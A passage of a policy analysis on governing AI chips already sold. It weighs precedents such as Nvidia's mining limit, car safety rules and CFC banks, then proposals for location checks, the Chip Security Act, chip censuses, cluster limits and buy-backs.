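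Products that last for years, such as graphics cards, cars and refrigerators, are better tests of that last assumption than leaded petrol, which drivers burn soon after they buy it. Once filling stations stop selling leaded petrol, even the oldest cars stop burning it, whereas a GPU owner who has downloaded a model needs only electricity to keep running it.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

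In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were competing with gamers for graphics cards. They used the cards for calculations that the Ethereum network rewarded with its own currency. Their revenue reached a record that April, according to The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021). Nvidia launched a separate product for miners in February and made its new RTX 3060 gaming card slower at mining Ethereum. In May it extended this slowdown to three cards it had been selling without it. The dates below come mainly from AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*.

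| Card | First sold | Limit on new cards | Time on sale without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | None announced | No end date |
| RTX 3080 | September 2020 | Late May 2021 | About 8 months |
| RTX 3070 | October 2020 | Late May 2021 | About 7 months |
| RTX 3060 Ti | December 2020 | Late May 2021 | About 6 months |
| RTX 3060 | February 2021 | From launch, revised in mid-May 2021 | None |

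Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining halved a GeForce card's mining speed, according to Notebookcheck. Nvidia's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* states that the limit applied only to newly manufactured cards, not to those customers had already bought.

Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the limit lost its main purpose about 16 months after the May 2021 announcement. If Nvidia sold RTX 3080s at a steady rate over the two years to September 2022, one-third of them would have had no limit. Since those cards mined twice as fast as the others, they would have provided half of all RTX 3080 mining capacity. Even a limit that worked perfectly would therefore have left much of the capacity untouched, because Ethereum mining ended before the older cards went out of use.

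HEXUS's *Nvidia announces GeForce RTX 30 series LHR graphics cards* indicates that the February limit on the RTX 3060 had already failed by the time Nvidia announced the May versions. Such a failure matters more than slow turnover because a weakness in one card usually exists in every card of the same design, so the share of governed GPUs could take years to build up and then collapse in weeks.

The limit also made old cards more attractive to miners. Nvidia's partners labelled the restricted cards "Lite Hash Rate" on the box, so buyers could tell them apart. An unrestricted RTX 3080 earned about twice as much from Ethereum as a restricted one, though it is unclear how much more miners paid for unrestricted cards. If a restriction on AI models had the same effect, owners would have a reason to repair old GPUs they would otherwise scrap, which would lower the loss rate.

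This precedent involved the same company and kind of product as the proposed chip rules, and Nvidia added the limit to existing designs within months, which fits the short lead time estimated for firmware. But Nvidia mainly wanted to change who bought its new cards, and the cards it had already sold hardly affected that aim. A restriction on AI models would instead try to control how people use their GPUs, and old GPUs can still do everything they could before.

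### Safety equipment in cars

The American car fleet shows how slowly a rule for new products takes effect when sales barely grow. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a nonprofit that studies insurance losses, predicts when 95% of vehicles will have each safety feature. Its report *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) bases these predictions on registration records, data on each model's equipment, and past trends.

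| Feature | First model year | US requirement for new vehicles | Share of vehicles in 2023 | Predicted year for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | September 2011 | 80% | 2034 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | May 2018 | 57% | 2040 |
| Automatic front braking | 2006 | None, but carmakers promised it by September 2022 | 28% | 2045 |
| Blind spot monitoring | 2007 | None | 30% | 2045 |

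The 80% figure for stability control, which helps drivers keep control in a skid, includes vehicles on which it was only an option, so the true share is probably somewhat lower. The two features that the government required are each predicted to reach 95% of vehicles 22 or 23 years after the requirement.

In the 2012 edition of its report, the Highway Loss Data Institute predicted that stability control would reach 95% in 2029. In the 2015 edition, it pushed the date to 2032. Part of the delay is probably because cars are lasting longer. Their average age is now 12.8 years, up about 10% in a decade, according to the National Safety Council.

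Car records can also be used to check the turnover formula, which assumes that old products drop out at a constant rate. *New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market* (2012) puts sales at about 10 million new cars a year and the fleet at 240 million. If owners scrapped 10 million cars a year regardless of age, a feature fitted to every new car would take about 70 years to reach 95% of the fleet. In practice, owners mostly scrap the oldest cars, so nearly every new car replaces one without the feature. At that rate, the share of cars with the feature would rise by about 4.2 percentage points a year and reach the whole fleet in 24 years. The share of vehicles with stability control rose from 47% in 2014 to 80% in 2023, or 3.7 points a year, which is much closer to the second calculation.

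The earlier estimates for gaming cards, which assumed constant sales, were that 90% coverage would take 30 years from a rule's start date if old cards failed at a constant rate and about 11 years if they wore out with age. The example of cars suggests that the shorter time is more realistic if gaming cards also wear out with age. But there is little evidence that they do, and an owner may keep an old card in a drawer for years at no cost, whereas an old car needs parking and repairs.

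Cars are a much poorer guide to datacenter GPUs, because the stock of GPUs turns over far faster. The institute expects new car registrations to grow by 0.7% a year, while AI computing power has recently been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year.

Buyers' incentives also differ. The 2015 edition estimated that requiring safety features on all 2016 models would bring forward the date of 95% coverage by at most six years, because carmakers were already adding the features and customers were buying them. Few customers would pay for a GPU that blocked some models, so adoption would depend almost entirely on a legal requirement. The institute's earlier research also found that cars with stability control stay in the fleet longer than cars without it, whereas GPU owners may keep the unrestricted products longest.

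A car with better safety equipment is less likely to crash, whatever other people drive, so equipping only some cars is still worthwhile. The benefit grows with the number of equipped cars on the road. The National Safety Council cites a projection that driver-assistance systems could prevent about 249,000 deaths in the United States between 2021 and 2050, a period in which many vehicles will still lack them.

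### CFCs in old refrigerators and foam

Manufacturers once widely used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in the late 1980s, controls the production and consumption of CFCs. All countries agreed to essentially end production of the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, by 2010. The protocol does not prohibit leaks from equipment that already contains CFCs. Scientists call the gas still inside such equipment a "bank".

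*Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) estimated the size of the banks from production records, leak rates and atmospheric measurements. It found that the banks could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years if nobody recovered the gas. The leaks would also warm the climate as much as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. For comparison, the European Union had pledged to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by about 7 billion tonnes in total between 2019 and 2030, according to *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*. That paper calls the leaking banks a "major gap" in the Protocol's strategy.

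The Protocol still supports Gomes's argument. It prevented large, widespread ozone losses, and the ozone layer is showing signs of recovery even though old equipment keeps leaking. A six-year delay does serious harm, but little compared with unlimited production.

However, the ozone layer responds to the amount of gas that escapes, and new refrigerators without CFCs do nothing to reduce the leaks from old ones. The Protocol therefore did not succeed by making old refrigerators a smaller fraction of the total. The relevant measure is the remaining stock, not the kind of fraction that Gomes expects to fall.

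Old stock is also hard to count. Lickley and colleagues showed that if true production of CFC-11 had been 5% higher than reported, one standard method would put the 2011 bank about 50% higher. The method subtracts everything that has escaped from everything ever produced, so a small percentage error in total production becomes a much larger percentage error in what is left. Estimates of surviving GPUs based on recorded sales minus recorded disposals would eventually have the same problem. *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks*, a later study by Lickley, Daniel and colleagues (2022), again found large reservoirs in old equipment more than a decade after the production deadline.

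Uncertainty about the banks helped to hide cheating. CFC-11 emissions rose after 2012 by more than the banks could explain. Investigators traced the increase mainly to eastern China, which appears to have curbed the illegal production since, according to Technology Networks' *Old equipment still emitting worrying levels of ozone depleting chemicals*. *Unfinished business* points out that poor estimates of the banks make illegal production harder to measure. A large legal stock of old GPUs could likewise help to hide newly made GPUs of the same design.

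The Protocol's exemptions also caused trouble. Its designers did not restrict gases that factories use to make other chemicals, because they expected the factories to contain and destroy them. Emissions of one such gas, carbon tetrachloride, were much larger than expected. A chip rule that exempted gaming cards because they seemed unimportant for AI could have a similar gap.

GPUs are a harder problem than CFC banks in one way, because a GPU can run a harmful model every day until it fails. The size of a CFC bank limits the damage it can do, since each kilogram can escape only once. On the other hand, some CFC equipment lasts several decades, probably longer than most GPUs will stay in use.

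### Harms that add up and harms that take one machine

In all three cases, each extra product made the problem slightly worse, but no single mining card caused the shortage of graphics cards and no single refrigerator caused the ozone hole. Governments and companies could therefore tolerate old products while they dealt with new ones.

Some harms from AI are additive too. The number of fraudulent messages criminals can generate depends on how much computing power they have, and a secret attempt to train a frontier model would need a lot of it. Gomes's argument holds for harms like these. The size of the old stock limits how large they can get in total, and the stock matters less for frontier training each year.

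Other harms need only one success. Suppose a model could give someone decisive help with a biological weapon and could run on a single graphics card. If n people want to misuse it and each has a probability p of obtaining an ungoverned card, the probability that at least one of them gets a card is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If there are ten such people, and cards are so scarce that each person has only a 50% chance of finding one, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is 99.9%. To get that probability below 10%, each person's chance would have to be about 1%. In the central scenario for consumer cards, 23 million ungoverned cards would remain ten years after the rule took effect, so finding one would be easy.

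Many harms fall between these extremes. At the rate in Nvidia's test, running 1,000 AI agents at once would require about 710 H200s, or less than 0.02% of the Hopper GPUs sold by the end of 2025. A harmful campaign of that size would be additive, but old chips could support many such campaigns for years. A rule for new chips therefore works best against harms that require a large share of the world's computing power.

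Gomes cites research in which ten training examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise a model's safeguards, and concludes that the most dangerous modifications need negligible computing power. Gomes uses this to argue for controls on hardware instead of on the release of models. But if these modifications need so little computing power, old hardware can make them too, which makes the single-machine problem worse.

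The best defence of Gomes's position is that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 24 Hopper GPUs, which few individuals own. Governed chips could give governments and companies time to prepare before smaller models gained the same abilities. Building a weapon also takes materials and practical skill, so access to a model may not be the main obstacle. Gomes adds that a control can be useful without being invulnerable, just as door locks are useful without stopping every burglar. The paper's initial rules are also modest. They would record large training runs and tie the most capable models to verified chips, without restricting what people can build.

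However, the extra time may be short, because models that fit on one gaming card have trailed the best models by only 6 to 12 months on average, though they may never match the best models' knowledge of obscure facts. Once people have downloaded a small model with a dangerous ability, a rule for new chips can't stop old cards from running it.

The reply is more convincing for harms that require only one machine. A rule for new chips could delay these harms by limiting access to the largest models, but it wouldn't stop them from becoming possible on hardware people already own. Preventing that would require measures that apply to the old chips, such as recalls or buy-backs.

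## Proposals for bringing chips already sold under control

A rule for chips already sold has to be applied to each one wherever it is now, not at the factory as with new chips. Proposals for doing this range from software updates to buy-backs. Most need help from the manufacturer, because only it can sign new firmware, and from the owner, who has to install the update or hand over the hardware.

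### Licences delivered by firmware update

The quickest proposal, from CNAS, is for chip companies to send exported AI chips a firmware update with an early version of an operating licence, tied to the terms of the export licence. If the authorities found that an owner had acquired a chip illegally, they could stop renewing the chip's operating licence.

CNAS suggests this mainly as a precaution for exports already planned to countries where diversion is likely. The manufacturer could install the firmware on those chips before shipping them. Updating a chip that a customer has been running for three years is harder, because the owner may decline the update or defeat it. CNAS's later steps would make tampering leave visible traces and then make it nearly impossible. Those steps need physical changes to the chip or its housing, so an update can't deliver them.

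Nvidia has some influence over existing customers because they rely on its drivers and programming software. It could make future versions work only with firmware that checks for a licence. Cloud companies would probably accept this, since their own customers expect current software. But Nvidia would lose this influence when it stops supporting a chip, which, judging by its past practice, would be between 2028 and 2031 for the A100. Even before then, owners who are content with older software could avoid the check by not updating.

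CNAS would prefer chip companies to make gaming and datacenter designs more distinct so that gaming cards need no controls, but that would help only with future cards.

### Checking where a chip is

Nvidia already sells GPUs whose location it can estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the company's software does this partly by measuring network delays. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of under 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres away. A GPU in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a server in Singapore in under 45 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

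The test must also show that the reply came from the right chip, not from another computer nearby. Attestation can prove this, but Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, doesn't offer it for Hopper GPUs, so their results depend more on the customer's honesty. Nvidia lists no support for the A100, the V100 or any gaming card.

Nvidia made the service optional at first. In November 2026 it reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol before they could become official partners, who get preferred access to new chips. At the end of the month it announced the wider requirement for specialised cloud companies outside the United States. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles* adds that Nvidia will inspect customers' sites after shipment and that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, can audit the records.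 Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The service covers about 100,000 GPUs, or roughly 1.3% of the 7.7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs sold by the end of 2025. Counting later sales would make the share smaller.

Smuggled chips are the least likely to be enrolled. Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). When the service was still voluntary, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much to stop smuggling, because operators could decline to take part. The new requirement partly answers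 that objection. If a cloud company enrols its GPUs and later sells some to a smuggler, those GPUs stop reporting, and an auditor can ask the company where they went. The requirement doesn't help with GPUs that disappeared before anyone enrolled them.

Checking a chip's location is far easier than restricting which models it runs. A location check needs only an occasional short signed message, and the chip otherwise works as before. Even a missing reply is useful, because it gives inspectors a reason to visit. A restriction on models would have to recognise a forbidden model even after somebody had changed it, and then stop it on a machine that the owner controls. Fleet Intelligence only reads data, so its success in locating chips would be little evidence that such a restriction could work.

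### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have also focused on location. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025, and its requirements have changed since. According to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, the House bill would require advanced chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The Senate bill would give companies 180 days to comply, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

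A House committee voted 42 to 0 in March 2026 to approve a lighter version of the Chip Security Act. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require tracking technology or remote shutdown, accepted companies' existing security practices, and let the Commerce Department waive some rules if they threatened American competitiveness. But Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a congressional press release, lists location verification as a main provision. Both accounts can be correct if a company can verify location without putting anything on the chip. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner says that the bill's definition includes physical checks as well as software.

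By December, the Act was set to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland. The closest provision to a restriction on models is a study in the Senate bill. The Commerce Department, with the Defense Department, would have a year to assess further mechanisms, including tamper prevention and "workload verification" (checking what kind of work a chip is doing). Commerce could then require such mechanisms within two years of the assessment. If Congress passed that provision in December 2026, the requirement could come by the end of 2029.

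Whether the Act covers a chip already sold depends on the words "re-export" and "transfer". A re-export moves an American product from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within the same country. If the final law keeps the wording in the House summary, the owner of an H100 in Malaysia could keep it without adding a new mechanism, but would have to add one before selling it to another Malaysian company. The Act would then gradually bring legal second-hand sales abroad under control. It would not affect chips that stay in the United States, where about 72% of AI computing power has ended up since 2022.

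The law covers gaming cards only if its definition of an advanced chip includes them. US export restrictions have stopped sales of the RTX 5090D in China. A definition based on those restrictions would therefore probably include the fastest gaming cards but leave out most cards that can run a 27-billion-parameter model.

The Act was close to passing in early December 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Act would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. By November, the Trump administration had discussed the Act with lawmakers but not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put the Act in the final bill.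 Both chambers still had to vote, but Eastland notes that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

Supporters argue that the Act would catch smugglers with little effort. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund says that chips already send out data on their temperature and power use, so adding a location check in software would take little work. It also argues that regulators could approve more exports if they could see where the chips went. Several companies supported the bill in a June 2026 letter and rejected the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. It also mentions a Justice Department case over a conspiracy to divert $2.5 billion of AI chips to China.

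Critics have mainly raised concerns about security and feasibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification would give attackers a new way into the systems that use these chips. That concern is serious for any feature that can switch a chip off remotely, but less so for software that only reports data and whose code anyone can inspect. An industry group that includes Nvidia had also called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That argument is weaker now that Nvidia has decided to require tracking for foreign cloud companies, but the software has mostly run for customers who agreed to use it, which is a much easier test than tracking chips held by smugglers.

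### A census of existing datacenter chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, plan for the existing stock in more detail. The paper is mainly about the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a proposed security processor sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip has done and, if governments agreed, enforce rules on what the chip does next. Governments could require flexHEGs on new datacenter chips, but Aarne and Petrie accept that many recent chips without them would remain and that someone could use those chips to break the rules.

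They would start with a census. An international body would use chipmakers' sales records and any government registries to list existing AI chips and their owners. Inspectors would then visit a random selection to check that the registered owner still had each chip and hadn't added it to a powerful, unregistered cluster. Inspectors would also look for unlisted chips in datacenters, while intelligence agencies searched for hidden sites. Aarne and Petrie would register even fairly weak datacenter chips, because a registry costs little and makes it easier to add stricter oversight later.

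Aarne and Petrie expect the census to have high coverage because a small number of multinational companies own most of these chips, keep them in large datacenters and already have to keep records for export control. They hope to reduce the unrecorded computing power to a level comparable to other minor sources, such as consumer cards. The sales estimates suggest this is realistic. At the end of 2025, consumer cards provided about 3 million H100e and datacenter chips 20 million, so the census would have had to find 85% of the datacenter total to leave a similar amount unrecorded. Five American companies held 71%, and if the census had found all of that, it would have needed to find only about half of what everyone else owned.

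China would leave the largest gap if it refused to take part, since it had about 10% of the total, or 2 million H100e. Aarne and Petrie also concede that a census could hardly prove that no government had a secret datacenter, and that governments might pressure their own companies to falsify records.

Random inspections are much better at catching large diversions than small ones. If inspectors check a fraction p of registered servers and n are missing, the chance of finding that at least one is missing is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula Aarne and Petrie use for testing newly made chips. Suppose inspectors check 1% of servers each year. If an owner has secretly sold 300 servers, inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing within the year. If the owner has sold 10, the chance is under 10%, and for a single server it is 1%. One server of eight A100s can hold Mistral Large 4, so a census would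 help much more against a secret attempt to train a frontier model than against a small group that wants to run an existing one.

The census would be easier to take before the large cloud companies retire their Hopper GPUs, which Microsoft's record suggests will happen between 2029 and 2031. Until then, a few owners should hold most of them. Afterward, census takers would have to trace them through resellers to thousands of buyers.

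### Limits on clusters without controls

A registry could also support a limit on how much uncontrolled hardware anyone may connect together. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments decide which clusters of chips without flexHEGs need reporting and which to ban. They don't propose a number, because it would depend on the technology and the risks at the time. They expect governments to lower the limit if inspections work badly or small clusters prove more dangerous than expected.

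A limit set in H100e would allow different amounts of memory depending on the chip, because the unit doesn't count memory. The next table shows what an illustrative limit of 16 H100e would allow. For comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1,560 GB of memory.

| GPU | H100e per GPU | Largest permitted cluster | Total memory | Copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB | 0.315 | 50 | 4,000 GB | 2 |
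| H100 | 1 | 16 | 1,280 GB | 0 |
| B300 | about 2.5 | 6 | about 1,740 GB | 1 |
| RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 38 | 1,216 GB | 0 |

The oldest GPU in the table ranks best. A rule meant to limit the use of models would need a second limit, on total memory. To exclude Mistral Large 4, that limit would have to be about 540 GB. Nearly every eight-GPU datacenter server in the world would exceed it, as would two B300s.

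Limits on cluster size are more useful against training models than against running them. Training a frontier model requires many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, whereas copies of a finished model can run on separate machines. An organisation could keep each of 100 clusters just below the limit and still run 100 copies. Aarne and Petrie think it unlikely that anyone will ever train a very powerful model across large numbers of home computers, which is one reason they concentrate on datacenters.

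### Retrofits and buy-backs

Aarne and Petrie hope that after the census, governments could recall "some fraction" of the registered chips and fit them with flexHEGs. They give no number or cost. Retrofitting would mean removing each GPU or server, sealing it in an enclosure with a security processor, and testing the result. Nobody could do this through software, and an owner could avoid it by not sending in the chip.

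Taking an H100 out of service for two weeks costs about $990 in lost rent, at $2.95 an hour. At that rate, the loss for all 4.3 million Hopper GPUs sold by the end of 2025 would be $4.3 billion, before parts and labour. The loss per GPU is about 5% of the price of a used H100, so the delay wouldn't rule out a retrofit. Capacity is the harder problem, because somebody would have to build facilities that could seal millions of GPUs to a standard that rival governments trusted.

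A government could instead buy the old chips and destroy them. The estimate below uses sales figures to the end of 2025 and approximate 2026 prices. For Blackwell, it uses the price of a new GPU because no used price was available. The price for gaming cards is an assumption, set above the roughly $660 per card that Nvidia is estimated to have received.

| Chips to buy | Number | Price each | Cost |
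|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs not owned by the five hyperscalers | 1.7 million | $20,000 | $34 billion |
| All Hopper GPUs | 4.3 million | $20,000 | $86 billion |
| All Blackwell GPUs | 3.4 million | $40,000 | $136 billion |
| Gaming cards with at least 16 GB | 15 million | $1,000 | $15 billion |

These sums are large, but a rich government could afford them. The whole Hopper generation would cost less than a third of what the hyperscalers spend on GPUs in a year. The actual cost would be higher than these estimates, because a buyer of this size would push up the price. An H100 rented out all year earns almost $26,000, so its owner would turn down an offer of $20,000.

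The cost also rises quickly with delay. In the central scenario for datacenter chips, 400 million H100e without governance features would be in use when the first governed chips went on sale at the start of 2030. If a used H100e cost $20,000 at the end of 2026 and its price then fell in line with the 30% yearly improvement in cost-effectiveness, it would cost about $9,100 three years later, and buying the whole stock would cost $3.6 trillion. By then a government could afford to buy only selected groups of chips, such as those that hyperscalers were about to resell.

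A buy-back makes more sense after the new rule takes effect, when each replacement has governance features. Until governed chips are available, owners who sell their GPUs will spend the money on new ones that are also ungoverned. The most useful time might be when a large cloud company retires a generation of chips, because they are cheap by then and still in one place.

Gaming cards are the cheapest group in the table and the hardest to collect. Millions of people own them, no registry lists them, and many owners would prefer to keep them. The people most likely to misuse a card are also the least likely to sell it to the government. If a buyback collected 80% of the 15 million cards, 3 million would remain. That would greatly reduce the total AI work gaming cards could do, but a person who wanted one card could still find it.

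### Whether to exempt consumer cards

Aarne and Petrie conclude that governments could probably leave consumer GPUs out altogether, because the cards are hard to collect in large numbers and a malicious owner could do little with a few. They acknowledge that the fastest gaming cards aren't much less powerful for AI than datacenter GPUs and may offer better value.

They argue that intelligence agencies and datacenter inspectors would soon notice a government or company using gaming cards on a large scale. Officials could also ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary customers. The sales estimates support this argument for large clusters, since one equal to 100,000 H100s would need about 240,000 RTX 5090s, or 30% of the estimated number sold in 2025. But running Mistral Large 4 takes only about 25 cards with 24 GB each, and nobody would notice a purchase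 of that size, especially if the cards were second-hand.

Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious people among these smaller users could run or modify models on gaming cards, but expect them to lack the weights of powerful models, because flexHEGs would protect the chips on which companies develop and run those models. However, flexHEGs cannot protect weights that developers publish. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trailed the best closed model by only 64 days, or Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on a single 24 GB card.

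The premise could become true for future models if developers stopped releasing the weights of dangerous ones, voluntarily or because a law required it. But that would be a control on publication, and the chips would contribute little to it. It would also have to work almost perfectly because, as Aarne and Petrie note, an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. The model could then spread like any other file.

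Their reply to this kind of problem is that controls need to cover only the moving frontier. More efficient methods let people reach a given level of capability with less hardware, but they also improve the largest models. Whoever has the most computing power should therefore stay ahead and can use the stronger models to defend against the weaker ones. A model that is dangerous today may be much less so in two years, when defenders have something better. On this view, an international agreement doesn't have to keep a fixed level of capability from everyone forever.

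This is the best argument for tolerating the old stock, and it works well where defenders can act quickly. In cybersecurity, the open model GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models. Software companies with access to the closed models could use that time to find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. But customers would also have to install the fixes in time, and many organisations take longer than six months to update old systems.

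The argument is weaker for biological weapons. Defence against a new disease may require a vaccine, factories to make it and a way to distribute it, and a better model can speed up only some of that work. A lead in computing power helps only if it lasts longer than the defence takes to put in place. Aarne and Petrie admit that small amounts of computing power could turn out to be a serious threat to international security.

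Even then, they would not restrict new gaming cards, because governments couldn't realistically recall the cards already sold. Malicious people would use those, so the world would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies anyway. Restricting new cards would only add administrative costs and make computing power harder to get. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest using a small tax on features such as fast networking, or other incentives, to make most new consumer chips more like games consoles, which don't easily run arbitrary software.

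The turnover estimates only partly support these proposals. In the central scenario, 35 million large gaming cards would be in use at the start of 2030. If their number grew by 20% a year without any restriction, there would be about 217 million ungoverned cards by 2040. If every new card from 2030 had a governance feature, there would be 23 million. That cut of almost 90% would help considerably against fraud or automated hacking, provided that the feature worked. It would not help against someone who needs only one card, because millions of ungoverned cards would remain.
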